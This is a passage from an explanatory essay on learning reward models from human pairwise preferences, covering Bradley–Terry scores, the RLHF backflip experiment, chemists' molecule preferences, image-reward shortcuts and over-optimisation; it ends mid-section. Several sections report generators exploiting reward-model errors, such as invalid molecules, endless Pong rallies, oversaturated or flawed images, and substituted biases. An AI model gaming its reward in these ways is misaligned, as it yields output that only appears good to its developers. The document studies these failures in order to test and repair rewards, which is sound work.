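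Large gaps are also much less certain than small ones. Thurstone warned that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable. If one judge out of 100 changes her mind and a chair wins 98 times instead of 99, the estimated gap falls by 0.70. A drop from 55 wins to 54 lowers it by only 0.04. If a chair wins all 100 times, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the developer has to add a penalty on large scores to get a finite answer.

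Equal proportions can correspond to unequal gaps if some items are harder to judge than others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens, in which impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as those of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as those of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Pictures of chairs could easily differ in this way, since a chair in shadow is harder to make out than one in plain light. The fuller versions of Thurstone's law allow each item its own amount of noise, but this almost doubles the number of unknowns, so the developer needs more comparisons to estimate them.

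Finally, scores can fit the judges' choices well and still be wrong. *Three Psychophysical Laws* points out that the proportions behind such a scale are "merely proportions of similar judgments", not of correct ones. If the same trick of perspective fools 73% of judges, the score will accurately reflect their mistaken choices.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

Statisticians had used such scores for decades to describe what people prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used them to train large neural networks by trial and error. A program may need thousands of hours of play to learn a video game, but with a reward model, people had to give feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

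Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the generator, which in this case controls a robot or plays a game, learns by trial and error to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, the system cuts clips of one or two seconds from these attempts and shows them to a person in pairs. The person can choose either clip, call a tie or press "can't tell". A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". In the third, the reward model learns from all the comparisons collected so far, and the generator starts using the updated version.

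The reward model predicts a reward for each moment, but the person compares whole clips, so Christiano and colleagues add up the predicted rewards over each clip and use the total as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. The person never marks which part of a clip was good. But if they keep preferring clips in which the robot leaves the ground, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give higher rewards to the moments in the air.

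"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also changes the formula to allow for mistakes. In the ordinary model, a judge almost never picks a clip that is much worse than the other, so a single careless click can produce a very large loss. The paper instead assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either answer then never falls below 5%, and the loss from a single answer never exceeds about 3.

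The researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. It isn't obvious how to write a formula that rewards a backflip, but it is easy to see which of two clips looks more like one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. In other experiments, a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a program learned to keep level with the other cars in a racing game after about 1,300.

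The researchers made all these comparisons themselves and offered videos as evidence, so the backflip shows that the method can work but not how reliably. They tested it more strictly on tasks with known reward formulas, which they hid from the system. Most of the judges were contractors, who typically took three to five seconds per pair. On eight simple robot tasks, 700 comparisons led to nearly the same performance as training on the true reward. The seven video games were harder. Programs improved on most of them with 5,500 comparisons, but the one playing *Q\*bert* never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

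In one task, teaching a four-legged robot to walk, human judgements worked better than the hand-written reward. The contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

The most important result for later work came when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start. In the game *Pong*, this sometimes produced a program that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The early clips came from a program that played at random, so the reward model learned only part of what matters in the game. When comparisons continue throughout training, people see the endless rally and can reject it.

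The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Comparisons by designers or chemists cost far more, and experts' choices are also harder to predict.

### What 35 chemists preferred

Medicinal chemists spend much of their time deciding which molecules are worth making. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to capture this skill at the drug company Novartis. Over several months, 35 chemists made more than 5,000 choices between pairs of molecules. The resulting reward model, MolSkill, illustrates the whole method, from the wording of the question to what happens when a generator optimises the score.

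Choung and colleagues kept the question deliberately vague. They asked the chemists to imagine the early stage of a search for an oral drug and choose which of two molecules they would follow up. The researchers wanted quick answers based on gut feeling, whether this came from how easy a molecule would be to make, how much it resembled known drugs or something else. They later called the question's simplicity a main limitation of the study.

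Before collecting most of the data, the researchers checked whether there was anything to learn. In two trial rounds, with 9 and 14 chemists, everyone judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeats with the order and sides changed. Agreement between chemists, corrected for chance, was 0.40 in the first round and 0.32 in the second. Agreement between a chemist's first and second answers was about 0.6 in both rounds. Carelessness alone can't easily explain this gap. Some chemists may have remembered their answers to the repeated pairs, but the chemists probably wanted partly different things.

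In the main study, however, Choung and colleagues treated all 35 chemists as a single judge and showed each pair to only one of them. This let them cover many more molecules, but they couldn't tell from the main data where the chemists would have disagreed.

The reward model was a fairly simple neural network that took in counts of the small substructures in a molecule and a list of standard chemical measurements. The researchers tested it using the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. On pairs left out of training, the AUROC rose from about 0.6 after 1,000 choices to above 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still rising when the study ended. On the pairs from the trial rounds, it levelled off at around 0.75 after the first 3,000 choices. Perfect prediction was never possible because the chemists agreed only moderately with each other.

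General knowledge of chemistry didn't seem to be a substitute for these choices. In *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 of the Novartis pairs to leading language models of 2024. The models' choices were often indistinguishable from guessing, although the best of them had answered other chemistry questions almost twice as well as the best human expert in the study. Those models are old and received the molecules only as strings of text, so newer ones may do better.

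Choung and colleagues then checked whether MolSkill's scores merely reproduced an existing formula. They compared the scores with a long list of standard measurements, and none had a correlation above 0.4. They concluded that the scores provide information about molecules that existing software doesn't. This slightly overstates the result, because MolSkill calculates its score partly from measurements of the same kind, so a combination of several might match it much better than any one does. The researchers had also removed molecules with extreme values of some of these measurements before the study began, and narrowing the range of a measurement usually lowers its correlations. The result does show that no single standard measurement could have replaced the chemists.

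### The drug-likeness formula

The closest match was QED, short for "quantitative estimate of drug-likeness", which Bickerton, Paolini and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying the chemical beauty of drugs*, designed partly to capture what chemists find attractive. It uses eight properties, including a molecule's mass, its tendency to dissolve in fat and the number of bonds around which it can rotate. For each property, Bickerton and colleagues fitted a curve to the values found in 771 approved drugs taken by mouth. The curve gives a desirability d, which is close to 1 for values common among those drugs and close to 0 for rare ones. In its simplest form, QED is the geometric mean of the eight desirabilities:

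QED = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₈)^⅛

With a geometric mean, one bad property is hard to make up for. A molecule with seven desirabilities of 1 and one of 0.01 gets 0.56, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.88.

Bickerton and colleagues compared the formula with the opinions of 79 chemists at AstraZeneca, another drug company, on about 17,000 molecules. The chemists had said yes or no to working on each one. The average QED was 0.67 for molecules they would work on and 0.49 for the others. Those they rejected as too complex averaged 0.34, which leaves an average of about 0.58 for the other rejected molecules, most of which they had called too simple. QED is therefore much better at identifying molecules that chemists find too complex than ones they find too simple.

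Choung and colleagues report that MolSkill captures drug-likeness better than QED. They tested how well each score could separate approved drugs and molecules from drug research from a control set, which a computer had generated by combining atoms in every permitted way. MolSkill separated the groups clearly, while QED hardly did. But the control molecules were much smaller than the drugs, which put QED at a disadvantage because it tends to give small molecules higher scores. When the researchers removed the larger drug molecules to make the sizes more similar, QED separated the groups well. MolSkill did better mainly on molecules with more than 30 atoms, not counting hydrogen. So the first comparison was partly a test of size, and the fair conclusion is that each score works better in a different size range.

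### Letting a generator use the chemists' score

To see what MolSkill rewards, Choung and colleagues used a generator to produce 500 molecules with the best scores it could find and 500 with the worst. They judged that the best looked like reasonable drugs, with moderately sized parts and common ring structures, while the worst had long floppy chains and reactive groups that a chemist would avoid.

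This worked only within the range of scores in the training data, which ran from about −9 to 9. When the generator pushed beyond that range, it began to produce odd molecules, including some that were not chemically valid. The network had not been trained on anything like them, and the generator was exploiting its scoring errors. The researchers therefore stopped optimising near the edge of the range. This is simple and sensible, but a strange molecule can also get an ordinary score, so staying within the range doesn't guarantee that the network has been trained on anything similar.

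MolSkill predicts which molecules chemists will choose, but the study did not follow the chosen molecules to see whether they made better drugs. Novartis uses the score to filter the tens of thousands of candidates that computers can now design. Imitating the chemists saves a great deal of time, but it also repeats any mistake they share.

### A narrower question about molecules

Neeser, Correia and Schwaller (2023), in *FSscore*, criticised MolSkill's objective, "general preference", as too loose. They asked only which of two molecules is easier to make. This clearer question let them take most of their comparisons from recorded chemical reactions instead of asking people. A reaction's product is usually harder to make than its ingredients, because making it requires the ingredients and then a further step. After training on a large collection of these pairs, their model ordered about 90%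 of unseen pairs correctly.

An expert then adjusts the model to the kind of molecule that matters for a project by comparing as few as 20 to 50 pairs. This is a hundredth of what Novartis collected, but the number needed depends heavily on the task. On a test where all the difficult molecules shared one obvious feature, 50 pairs gave nearly perfect results. On PROTACs, large molecules made of two active parts joined by a linker, 50 pairs raised accuracy only from 53% to 57%. The model needed 500 pairs to predict chemists' general ratings of complexity better than the SA score, an old rule-based formula.

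In the most useful test, Neeser and colleagues trained a generator to design molecules that would fit a particular receptor in the brain, then trained it further to design ones that were easier to produce. With FSscore as the reward, at least 40% of the molecules were already on sale in a commercial catalogue, compared with 17% for the SA score. Molecules on sale can certainly be made, so this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. One version of FSscore had learned from the same catalogue, but the version that learned from an expert also did much better than the SA score. However, using FSscore made the predicted fit to the receptor somewhat worse.

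The two projects differ partly because which item is "easier to make" is a matter of fact, while which is "preferred" may not be. A developer could use the same trick for chairs by damaging pictures of real ones, for example by merging two legs. Each picture and its damaged copy would form a pair with a known answer, so the judges could concentrate on faults that nobody knows how to produce on purpose. However, the model might learn to recognise traces of the editing software instead of the fault.

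### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A comparison gives the most information when the two items are evenly matched. Asking people to choose between a solid chair and a broken one adds little, because the result is already predictable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the gap between two items' scores is P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the first item wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one item wins 95% of the time, so an answer about an even match gives about five times as much information.

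But a predicted chance of 50% can have two causes. The chairs may be equally good, in which case more answers will be random, or the reward model may not have learned which is better. To tell these apart, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. Suppose all three give chair A a 50% chance against B, while for C against D they give 10%, 50% and 90%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but only the second is worth asking a judge about. The system considered ten times as many pairs as it needed and asked people about those for which the three models' predictions varied most.

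Choung and colleagues did something similar with one model. They ran it 100 times on each pair, switching off a random fifth of its internal units each time, and chose the pairs for which the predicted gap varied most. A model that has learned a firm rule usually gives much the same answer with some units missing. They also sorted the molecules into 1,000 clusters of similar structures and allowed only one comparison between any two clusters in each batch. Without this limit, selecting for uncertainty can fill a whole batch with near-copies of one puzzling molecule.

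There is little evidence that selecting pairs carefully is worth the effort. Christiano and colleagues, who called their selection method a crude approximation, found that in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. One likely problem is that models disagree most about strange or confusing clips, which people can't judge well either. Choung and colleagues used their selection method for every batch after the first, so we can't tell how much of the rise in accuracy came from selection.

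After the first trial round, the chemists complained about another kind of bad pair, a choice between "plague" and "cholera" in which both molecules contained parts known to be toxic. Choung and colleagues filtered out such molecules before the second round. This made the judges' work more sensible, but MolSkill never learned to score such molecules poorly, so anyone who uses it has to apply the same filters first.

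For a new project, it is probably safest to choose perhaps half the pairs at random from the generator's latest outputs and the rest by disagreement. The random half is a safeguard in case the selection method fails. Some of those random pairs can also be kept out of training to measure the reward model's accuracy, which a test of only the hardest pairs would underestimate.

### When preferences go in a circle

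Even with perfect data, a single score can't represent some preferences. Suppose a judge rates three chairs for sturdiness and looks:

| Chair | Sturdiness | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 3 | 1 |
| Ash | 2 | 2 |
| Pine | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a buyer picks the sturdier of two chairs unless their sturdiness ratings differ by less than two points, in which case she picks the better-looking one. She prefers ash to oak and pine to ash because each pair is close in sturdiness and she likes the look of the first more. Oak is at least two points sturdier than pine, so she prefers oak to pine. Her choices form a circle even though she follows a clear rule. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores for the three chairs are all equal, so the model predicts that she will choose at random.

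The usual fix is to train a model that looks at both chairs together and predicts the winner, without scoring either one separately. This model can represent any circular pattern of preferences, but it makes optimisation harder. Ranking 100 outputs takes 100 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 predictions. There may also be no best output. A developer can reward the generator for its average win rate against a fixed set of rivals, but this reduces the predictions to a single score again, one that depends on which rivals are in the set.

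Developers should check for circles before accepting these drawbacks. They can ask judges to compare all three pairs in a sample of triples. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of the triples, but the designers whom Zhu and colleagues studied never produced one. Circles may be more common when items differ in many ways, but an individual judge's preferences will often fit a single score fairly well.

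### When judges want different things

A more common problem is that several judges each rank the items consistently, but their rankings differ. Thurstone thought a group could safely be treated like a single noisy judge only if it was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features.

Chemists appear to be split in this way. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2012) asked 19 chemists to pick promising starting points from about 4,000 small molecules. Simple models predicted most chemists' choices well, usually from only one or two kinds of property. Several chemists relied on the same property but wanted opposite values of it. For example, one favoured molecules with one or two separate rings, while another rejected these and liked certain structures with three fused rings. Asking the chemists about their criteria would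 not have revealed the split, because their answers were unrelated to the properties that predicted their choices.

Pooling the choices of such judges can produce a winner that the majority didn't prefer. Suppose that 60 of 100 judges like ornate chairs and 40 like plain ones. They compare three chairs: an ornate one, a plain one, and a copy of the plain one with a scratched seat. From best to worst, the 60 rank them ornate, plain, scratched, and the 40 rank them plain, scratched, ornate.

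| Pair | Actual votes | Votes expected from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ornate against plain | 60 to 40 | 42 to 58 |
| Ornate against scratched | 60 to 40 | 78 to 22 |
| Plain against scratched | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |

The ornate chair wins both its contests, but the plain chair gets the highest score. When every pair is compared the same number of times, the best-fitting scores always rank items by total wins, and the plain chair has 140 to the ornate chair's 120. If the developer had left out the scratched chair, which nobody would put first, the ornate chair would have scored highest.

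The order came from the choice of which chairs to show, and a generator trained on the score would make plain chairs for a group that mostly prefers ornate ones. Perhaps it should count that the 40 judges dislike the ornate chair so much that they would rather have a scratched one, but the developer never decided that it should. A better formula for combining the votes would not remove the difficulty altogether. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that theorems about voting show no method can satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

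The most direct solution is to fit a separate score for each judge, but this leaves less data for each score. The Novartis chemists made about 150 choices each on average, and the model trained on their pooled choices was barely better than guessing after 1,000 choices. A developer can reduce the number of choices needed from each judge by training one model on everyone's choices and then adjusting a copy for each judge. FSscore's results with 20 to 50 pairs suggest that this can work for simple differences in taste, though probably not for subtle ones.

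A developer who doesn't know which judge made which choice can have the reward model predict a range of scores for each output. The ornate chair would get a wide range and the plain chair a narrow one. The developer could then train the generator to produce outputs whose lowest likely score is still good, so that few people would hate them. This tends to favour safe, ordinary designs. Also, a wide range may mean either that the judges disagree or just that the picture is hard to make out.

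Giving less weight to judges who often disagree with the rest takes even less work, and it works well against judges who click at random. But it can't distinguish a careless judge from a careful one with unusual taste.

To find out which of these repairs is needed, the developer has to show some pairs to several judges, which leaves fewer judgements for new pairs. If ten chemists had judged each of 50 pairs, using a tenth of the 5,000 Novartis choices, the model would have learned from slightly fewer molecules, but the researchers could have seen which kinds of molecule the chemists disagreed about and whether the same chemists were always on the same side.

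## Testing whether the score notices implausible objects

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they left out of its training. High accuracy shows that the model has learned something that correlates with people's choices, but not what that is. If the chairs people preferred were usually also better lit, a model that scores only the lighting will do well, because the held-out pairs have the same pattern. Researchers call such a feature a *shortcut*. Colour, length and size are common shortcuts, and molecule size explained part of MolSkill's apparent success at recognising drugs.

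Held-out pairs are also a poor test for rare flaws. Suppose that only 5% of pairs are decided by a structural flaw, such as merged chair legs, and that a reward model gets 75% of the other pairs right. If it guesses on the flawed pairs, its overall accuracy is 73.75%. If it spots every flaw, its accuracy is 76.25%. A developer could easily overlook the difference, but a generator trained with the model that guesses isn't rewarded for keeping the legs apart.

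A gap like this appears in results for HPS (Human Preference Score), the family of image-scoring models that includes HPSv2.1. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report that HPS predicted about 73% of people's choices in two collections of images. But Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, gave it pairs in which only one image had a structural flaw, and it chose the sound image just 53% of the time. (The two papers may have used different versions of HPS.)

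### Building pairs that isolate a flaw

The direct way to test a score is to compare pairs of images that differ mainly in the flaw of interest, such as a picture of a normal chair and an edited copy in which two legs merge. If the flaw doesn't affect the score, the normal chair will score higher in about half the pairs. If it scores higher in far fewer than half, the score is probably rewarding something that comes with the flaw.

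The score may respond to traces of the editing instead of the flaw. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, addressed the same problem in text by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other, so both carried traces of rewriting. For chairs, a developer could merge the legs in a picture, separate them again with the same editor, and compare the two edited pictures.

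People should judge the pairs as well, because they may like a feature suspected of being a shortcut. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three people's choices on each of 100 pairs for every feature they studied. The reward models they tested scored answers formatted as lists higher 89.5% of the time, but people mostly preferred the lists too, and the models' choices differed from the majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. The choices differed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

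Even a slight imbalance in the training data may encourage a shortcut. In a sample of the data behind these reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then trained the models on extra pairs that labelled the exaggerated answer as worse, but this reduced average disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

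### Attractive faces

Image scores also have shortcuts. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, changed 40 features, such as hair colour or nose shape, one at a time in 100 pictures of faces and measured how closely each score followed each change. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with four of the five preference scores, including HPSv2.1 (0.68) and PickScore (0.64), another widely used model trained on people's choices between images. Its correlation with the fifth, ImageReward, was only 0.30.

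HPSv3, a later version of HPS, also tended to give attractive faces higher scores in unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35. The editing program might have produced cleaner images when it made faces more attractive, but that can't be the whole explanation.

The shortcut became much more harmful when the researchers optimised the score. They asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its random starting point in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. A separate model rated the faces' attractiveness from 0 to 1, and the average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score went up as the faces stopped matching the prompt, even though it is supposed to reward images that match.

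The bias probably comes from the judges. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank faces that were presented as all generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to rank those they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. ImageReward's judges were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and the match with the prompt, which may be why its scores depend less on beauty.

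### How eight scores did on flawed images

Hong and colleagues tested existing scores on 202 pairs of generated images. The two images in each pair came from the same prompt, and human judges had marked one as sound and the other as flawed. The table gives results for seven of the scores, counting ties as half right.

| Score | What it is meant to measure | Preferred sound image | Tie | Preferred flawed image | Accuracy |
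|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| GDino | presence of the requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | visual appeal | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

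With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually give a result within seven percentage points of 50%, so HPS and DeQA did no better than chance. The Aesthetic Score falls just below that range, so it seems to rate the flawed images higher. The eighth score, an image-quality measure called MANIQA, showed this tendency more strongly, rating the flawed image higher in 122 pairs.

These pairs are less tightly controlled than edited ones because their images could also differ in colour, lighting and composition. HPS might therefore penalise flaws but give more weight to colour. In one pair, made from a prompt for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, HPS gave the flawed image 0.336 and the plausible one 0.329, a small difference that could have many causes. The cause hardly matters for training, because a generator learns from the total score, and a penalty that brighter colours can outweigh won't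 stop it from producing flawed chairs.

The ties are a different kind of failure. GDino, which uses an object detector, was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where its scores differed, but it gave both images the same score in the other 143. A detector can recognise a chair with merged legs as a chair, and if the generator already gets the full score for that chair, fixing the legs doesn't increase its reward.

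ImageReward did best of the existing scores, and its judges' instructions had emphasised fidelity. This fits the evidence that what judges are asked matters, but ImageReward also differs from HPS in its design and training data, so the instructions may not be the reason it did best.

### What training on these scores produced

Hong and colleagues then used several of the scores as rewards for Janus-Pro, an openly available image generator. Training on HPS made the colours vivid and the backgrounds striking, until many images looked oversaturated. The measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Training on GDino or ORM produced plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. This raised the training score but made the pictures less varied and realistic.

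Structural flaws appeared with every reward. Examples include warped tennis rackets and people with duplicated limbs. One prompt asked for a person to the right of a bear, and the resulting image showed a human body with a bear's head. Combining HPS with GDino made training steadier, but the flaws and the unnatural colours remained.

Combining scores can work when their biases differ. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that PickScore favours dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. Averaging the choices of several scores gave the best results, probably because their biases partly cancelled out. But if none of the scores penalises merged chair legs, their average won't either.

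### Adding a flaw detector

Hong and colleagues added a detector called ArtifactReward to repair the reward. It uses a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

They tuned only the wording of the question given to the vision-language model, not the model itself, using about 200 images labelled as flawed or sound. A program collected the images that the model misjudged with the current question, had a language model suggest better versions, and kept the wordings that best separated flawed images from sound ones. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

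ArtifactReward chose the sound image in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 80%. But Hong and colleagues don't say whether the tuning images also appear in the test pairs. If they do, the result is probably too high. If the tuning images made up 100 of the test pairs and the detector got all of those right, its accuracy on the other 102 would be only about 61%. This is an extreme case, since a question a few sentences long can't encode 200 images, but only a test on separate images would show whether the 80% is inflated.

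The benchmark results don't depend on those pairs. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gave the table's scores for realism and aesthetic quality. Another model scored faithfulness, meaning how accurately an image matches reality or the intended meaning. The researchers trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward used in training | Realism, 1B | Aesthetic quality, 1B | Faithfulness, 1B | Realism, 7B | Faithfulness, 7B |
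|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.764 | 0.55 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.757 | 0.47 | 0.854 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.930 | 0.66 | 1.068 |

Adding the detector to HPS raised the small model's realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. The lower aesthetic score may partly reflect less saturated colours, so it isn't necessarily a loss.

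The small model's realism also rose from 0.36 to 0.45 after training on HPS alone, which is puzzling if HPS encourages flaws. The most likely explanation is that the realism mark covers much more than structure. The small model's original images were poor in many ways, so better lighting and detail could raise the mark even when limbs were duplicated. The larger model had less room for such improvements, and training it on HPS lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Faithfulness also fell slightly for both models.

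GPT-4o may also have missed some of the flaws, since vision-language models often misperceive images. The evidence that HPS *increased* flaws is weaker than the evidence that it failed to remove them. It consists mainly of example images from trained models and ArtifactReward's scores, which did not rise meaningfully during training on any of the existing rewards. A better test would have people count the flaws in images from the original and trained models without knowing which model made each image.

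How the detector is used in the reward also matters. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, examined 205 failures of an image generator they had trained. They found two recurring exploits: garbled, unrequested text, and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each and tried two ways of using them. One added points for avoiding the exploits. The other, a veto, cancelled any positive preference reward for an image with an exploit but gave no points for avoiding one.

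The veto worked much better than adding points. With a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, the generator beat its original version in 63% of comparisons with the veto and in 53% with added points. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged these comparisons. A veto gives the generator less to exploit, because images can't gain points just by satisfying the detector. But the win rate was already 64% without either detector, so the detectors changed which comparisons the generator won without raising the total. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the detectors raised the win rate to 66%.

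### Videos and 3D objects

Every frame of a video may look fine even though the sequence is impossible. A cup might vanish behind a hand, or rise from a table before a robot's gripper reaches it. A score computed separately for each frame could miss both. With a physics simulator, it is fairly easy to make matched pairs of videos that show the same scene obeying a physical law and breaking it. *Proprio* (2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, called LikePhys.

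Videos from real generators need human ratings, and the judges need precise instructions. For *PhysInOne* (2026), 34 people ranked 801 generated videos by physical plausibility. They first watched a reference video of how the scene should unfold, and their rules included a ban on objects suddenly appearing, disappearing or duplicating. Some studies also rate plausibility separately from other qualities. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) asked separately about physics, visual quality and the match with the prompt, while *SoliReward* (2025) used separate pass-or-fail labels for deformed subjects and physical plausibility.

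Learned scores often agree poorly with such ratings. Chu, Zheng and colleagues (*WorldPhy*, 2026) had four people with experience in robotics check generated videos of robots for six kinds of physical fault, such as objects passing through each other. The correlation between their ratings and seven existing video scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, which was designed to judge physical plausibility, reached only 0.09, perhaps because the robot videos were too unlike the ones it was trained on.

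Chu and colleagues trained their own score, WorldPhyReward, on more than 10,000 of the human ratings, and its correlation was 0.62. The test videos came from the same three generators as the training videos, which gave WorldPhyReward an advantage over the other scores. But it predicted people's preferences in 38 of 50 pairs of videos from other generators, almost as many as the 39 of 50 from familiar ones. The best existing score predicted 28 of the unfamiliar pairs correctly. Fifty pairs is a small test, and people chose the video they preferred rather than the one that looked more physically plausible.

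WorldPhyReward was least accurate when judging whether the robot's contact with an object explained the object's movement (70%) and whether objects were properly supported and moved naturally (66%). Guessing would get about 50%. WorldPhyReward also gave all 13 video generators in the study their lowest marks on these two questions. If a developer trained a generator on this score, the feedback would be least reliable where the generator most needed to improve. Chu and colleagues leave such training to future work.

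Asking a model specific questions about a video is an alternative to using a single learned score. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) combines the answers to such questions, and it agreed with human ratings about as well as, or better than, the learned scores it was compared with, including VideoPhy-2-AutoEval. This fits Hong and colleagues' experience with ArtifactReward, since many physical faults are easy to name.

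3D objects make it easier to control what differs within a pair. A program can merge two legs of a chair in the 3D model, then render both versions with the same material, lighting and camera, so neither picture contains traces of image editing. A simulator can also test whether each chair stands up.

A developer who scores pictures of a 3D chair should include several angles, but averaging the scores can hide a fault. If merged legs are visible in one of eight pictures and lower that picture's score by 1, the average falls by only 0.125. Using the lowest of the eight scores keeps the full penalty, but a single awkward angle could then give a sound chair a low score.

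### A procedure for testing a score

The first step is to list the suspected shortcuts. A developer can look for common features in the highest-scoring outputs, then examine held-out pairs on which the score and people disagree. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the second method for text. It proposes reasons for each disagreement, edits the answers to test them, and keeps only the reasons that pass. *UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for suspicious patterns and found known biases towards length and formatting without being told to look for them. But if a search finds nothing, the program may just be unable to describe the shortcut.

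The developer then needs three kinds of pairs for each shortcut. If the flaw is merged legs and the suspected shortcut is warm evening light, the pairs would be:

| Pair | What it tests | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chair and flawed chair in the same light | whether the score notices the flaw | prefers the sound chair |
| The same sound chair in evening light and in plain light | whether the light affects the score | little difference |
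| Sound chair in plain light and flawed chair in evening light | whether the light can outweigh the flaw | prefers the sound chair |

The third kind of test matters most for training. Suppose that merged legs lower the score by 0.3 and evening light raises it by 0.8. The score will pass every test of the first kind, but a flawed chair in evening light will score 0.5 higher than a sound chair without it. A generator can then raise its score more by changing the light than by fixing the legs.

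The developer should set the pass mark before seeing the results, and base it on how well people do on the same pairs. A result of 80% is poor for the score if people choose the sound chair 95% of the time, but quite good if people do so only 82% of the time. With 200 pairs, a result of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a small test can't show whether a result near the pass mark is a real pass. The developer should count ties separately, and must keep the test pairs and other versions of the same pictures out of any tuning.

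Finally, the developer has to repeat the test on outputs of the trained generator, because training changes which flaws remain. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 chairs have merged legs and a detector catches 80 of them. If training removes exactly the flaws that the detector catches, the remaining 20 will all be ones it misses. The detector would still get 80% on the original pairs but would catch none of the flaws in the new outputs.

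Training can also replace one shortcut with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised long answers while training a small language model. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended factual questions less accurately. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The researchers prove that tests on the original data alone can't distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, and none of the 30 published repairs they reviewed reported enough evidence to tell. The repeated test should therefore cover every shortcut on the list, even if the developer repaired only one. People also need to check a sample of the new outputs for shortcuts that weren't on the list, and each one they find needs new pairs.

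## Deciding how far to optimise against the score

A score that passes these tests can still reduce quality if a developer optimises against it too hard. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a generator has only three possible outputs:

| Output | Share of the generator's outputs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
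| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy is a good guide to the quality of what the generator normally produces. Given two different outputs, it scores the better one higher 92% of the time. But the third output, which is rare, has the lowest quality and the highest score. If training maximised the score completely, the generator would produce only that output, and its average quality would fall from 0.74 to 0.4.

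Best-of-n sampling shows what happens on the way there. With these three outputs, keeping the highest-scoring of n samples gives:

| n | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

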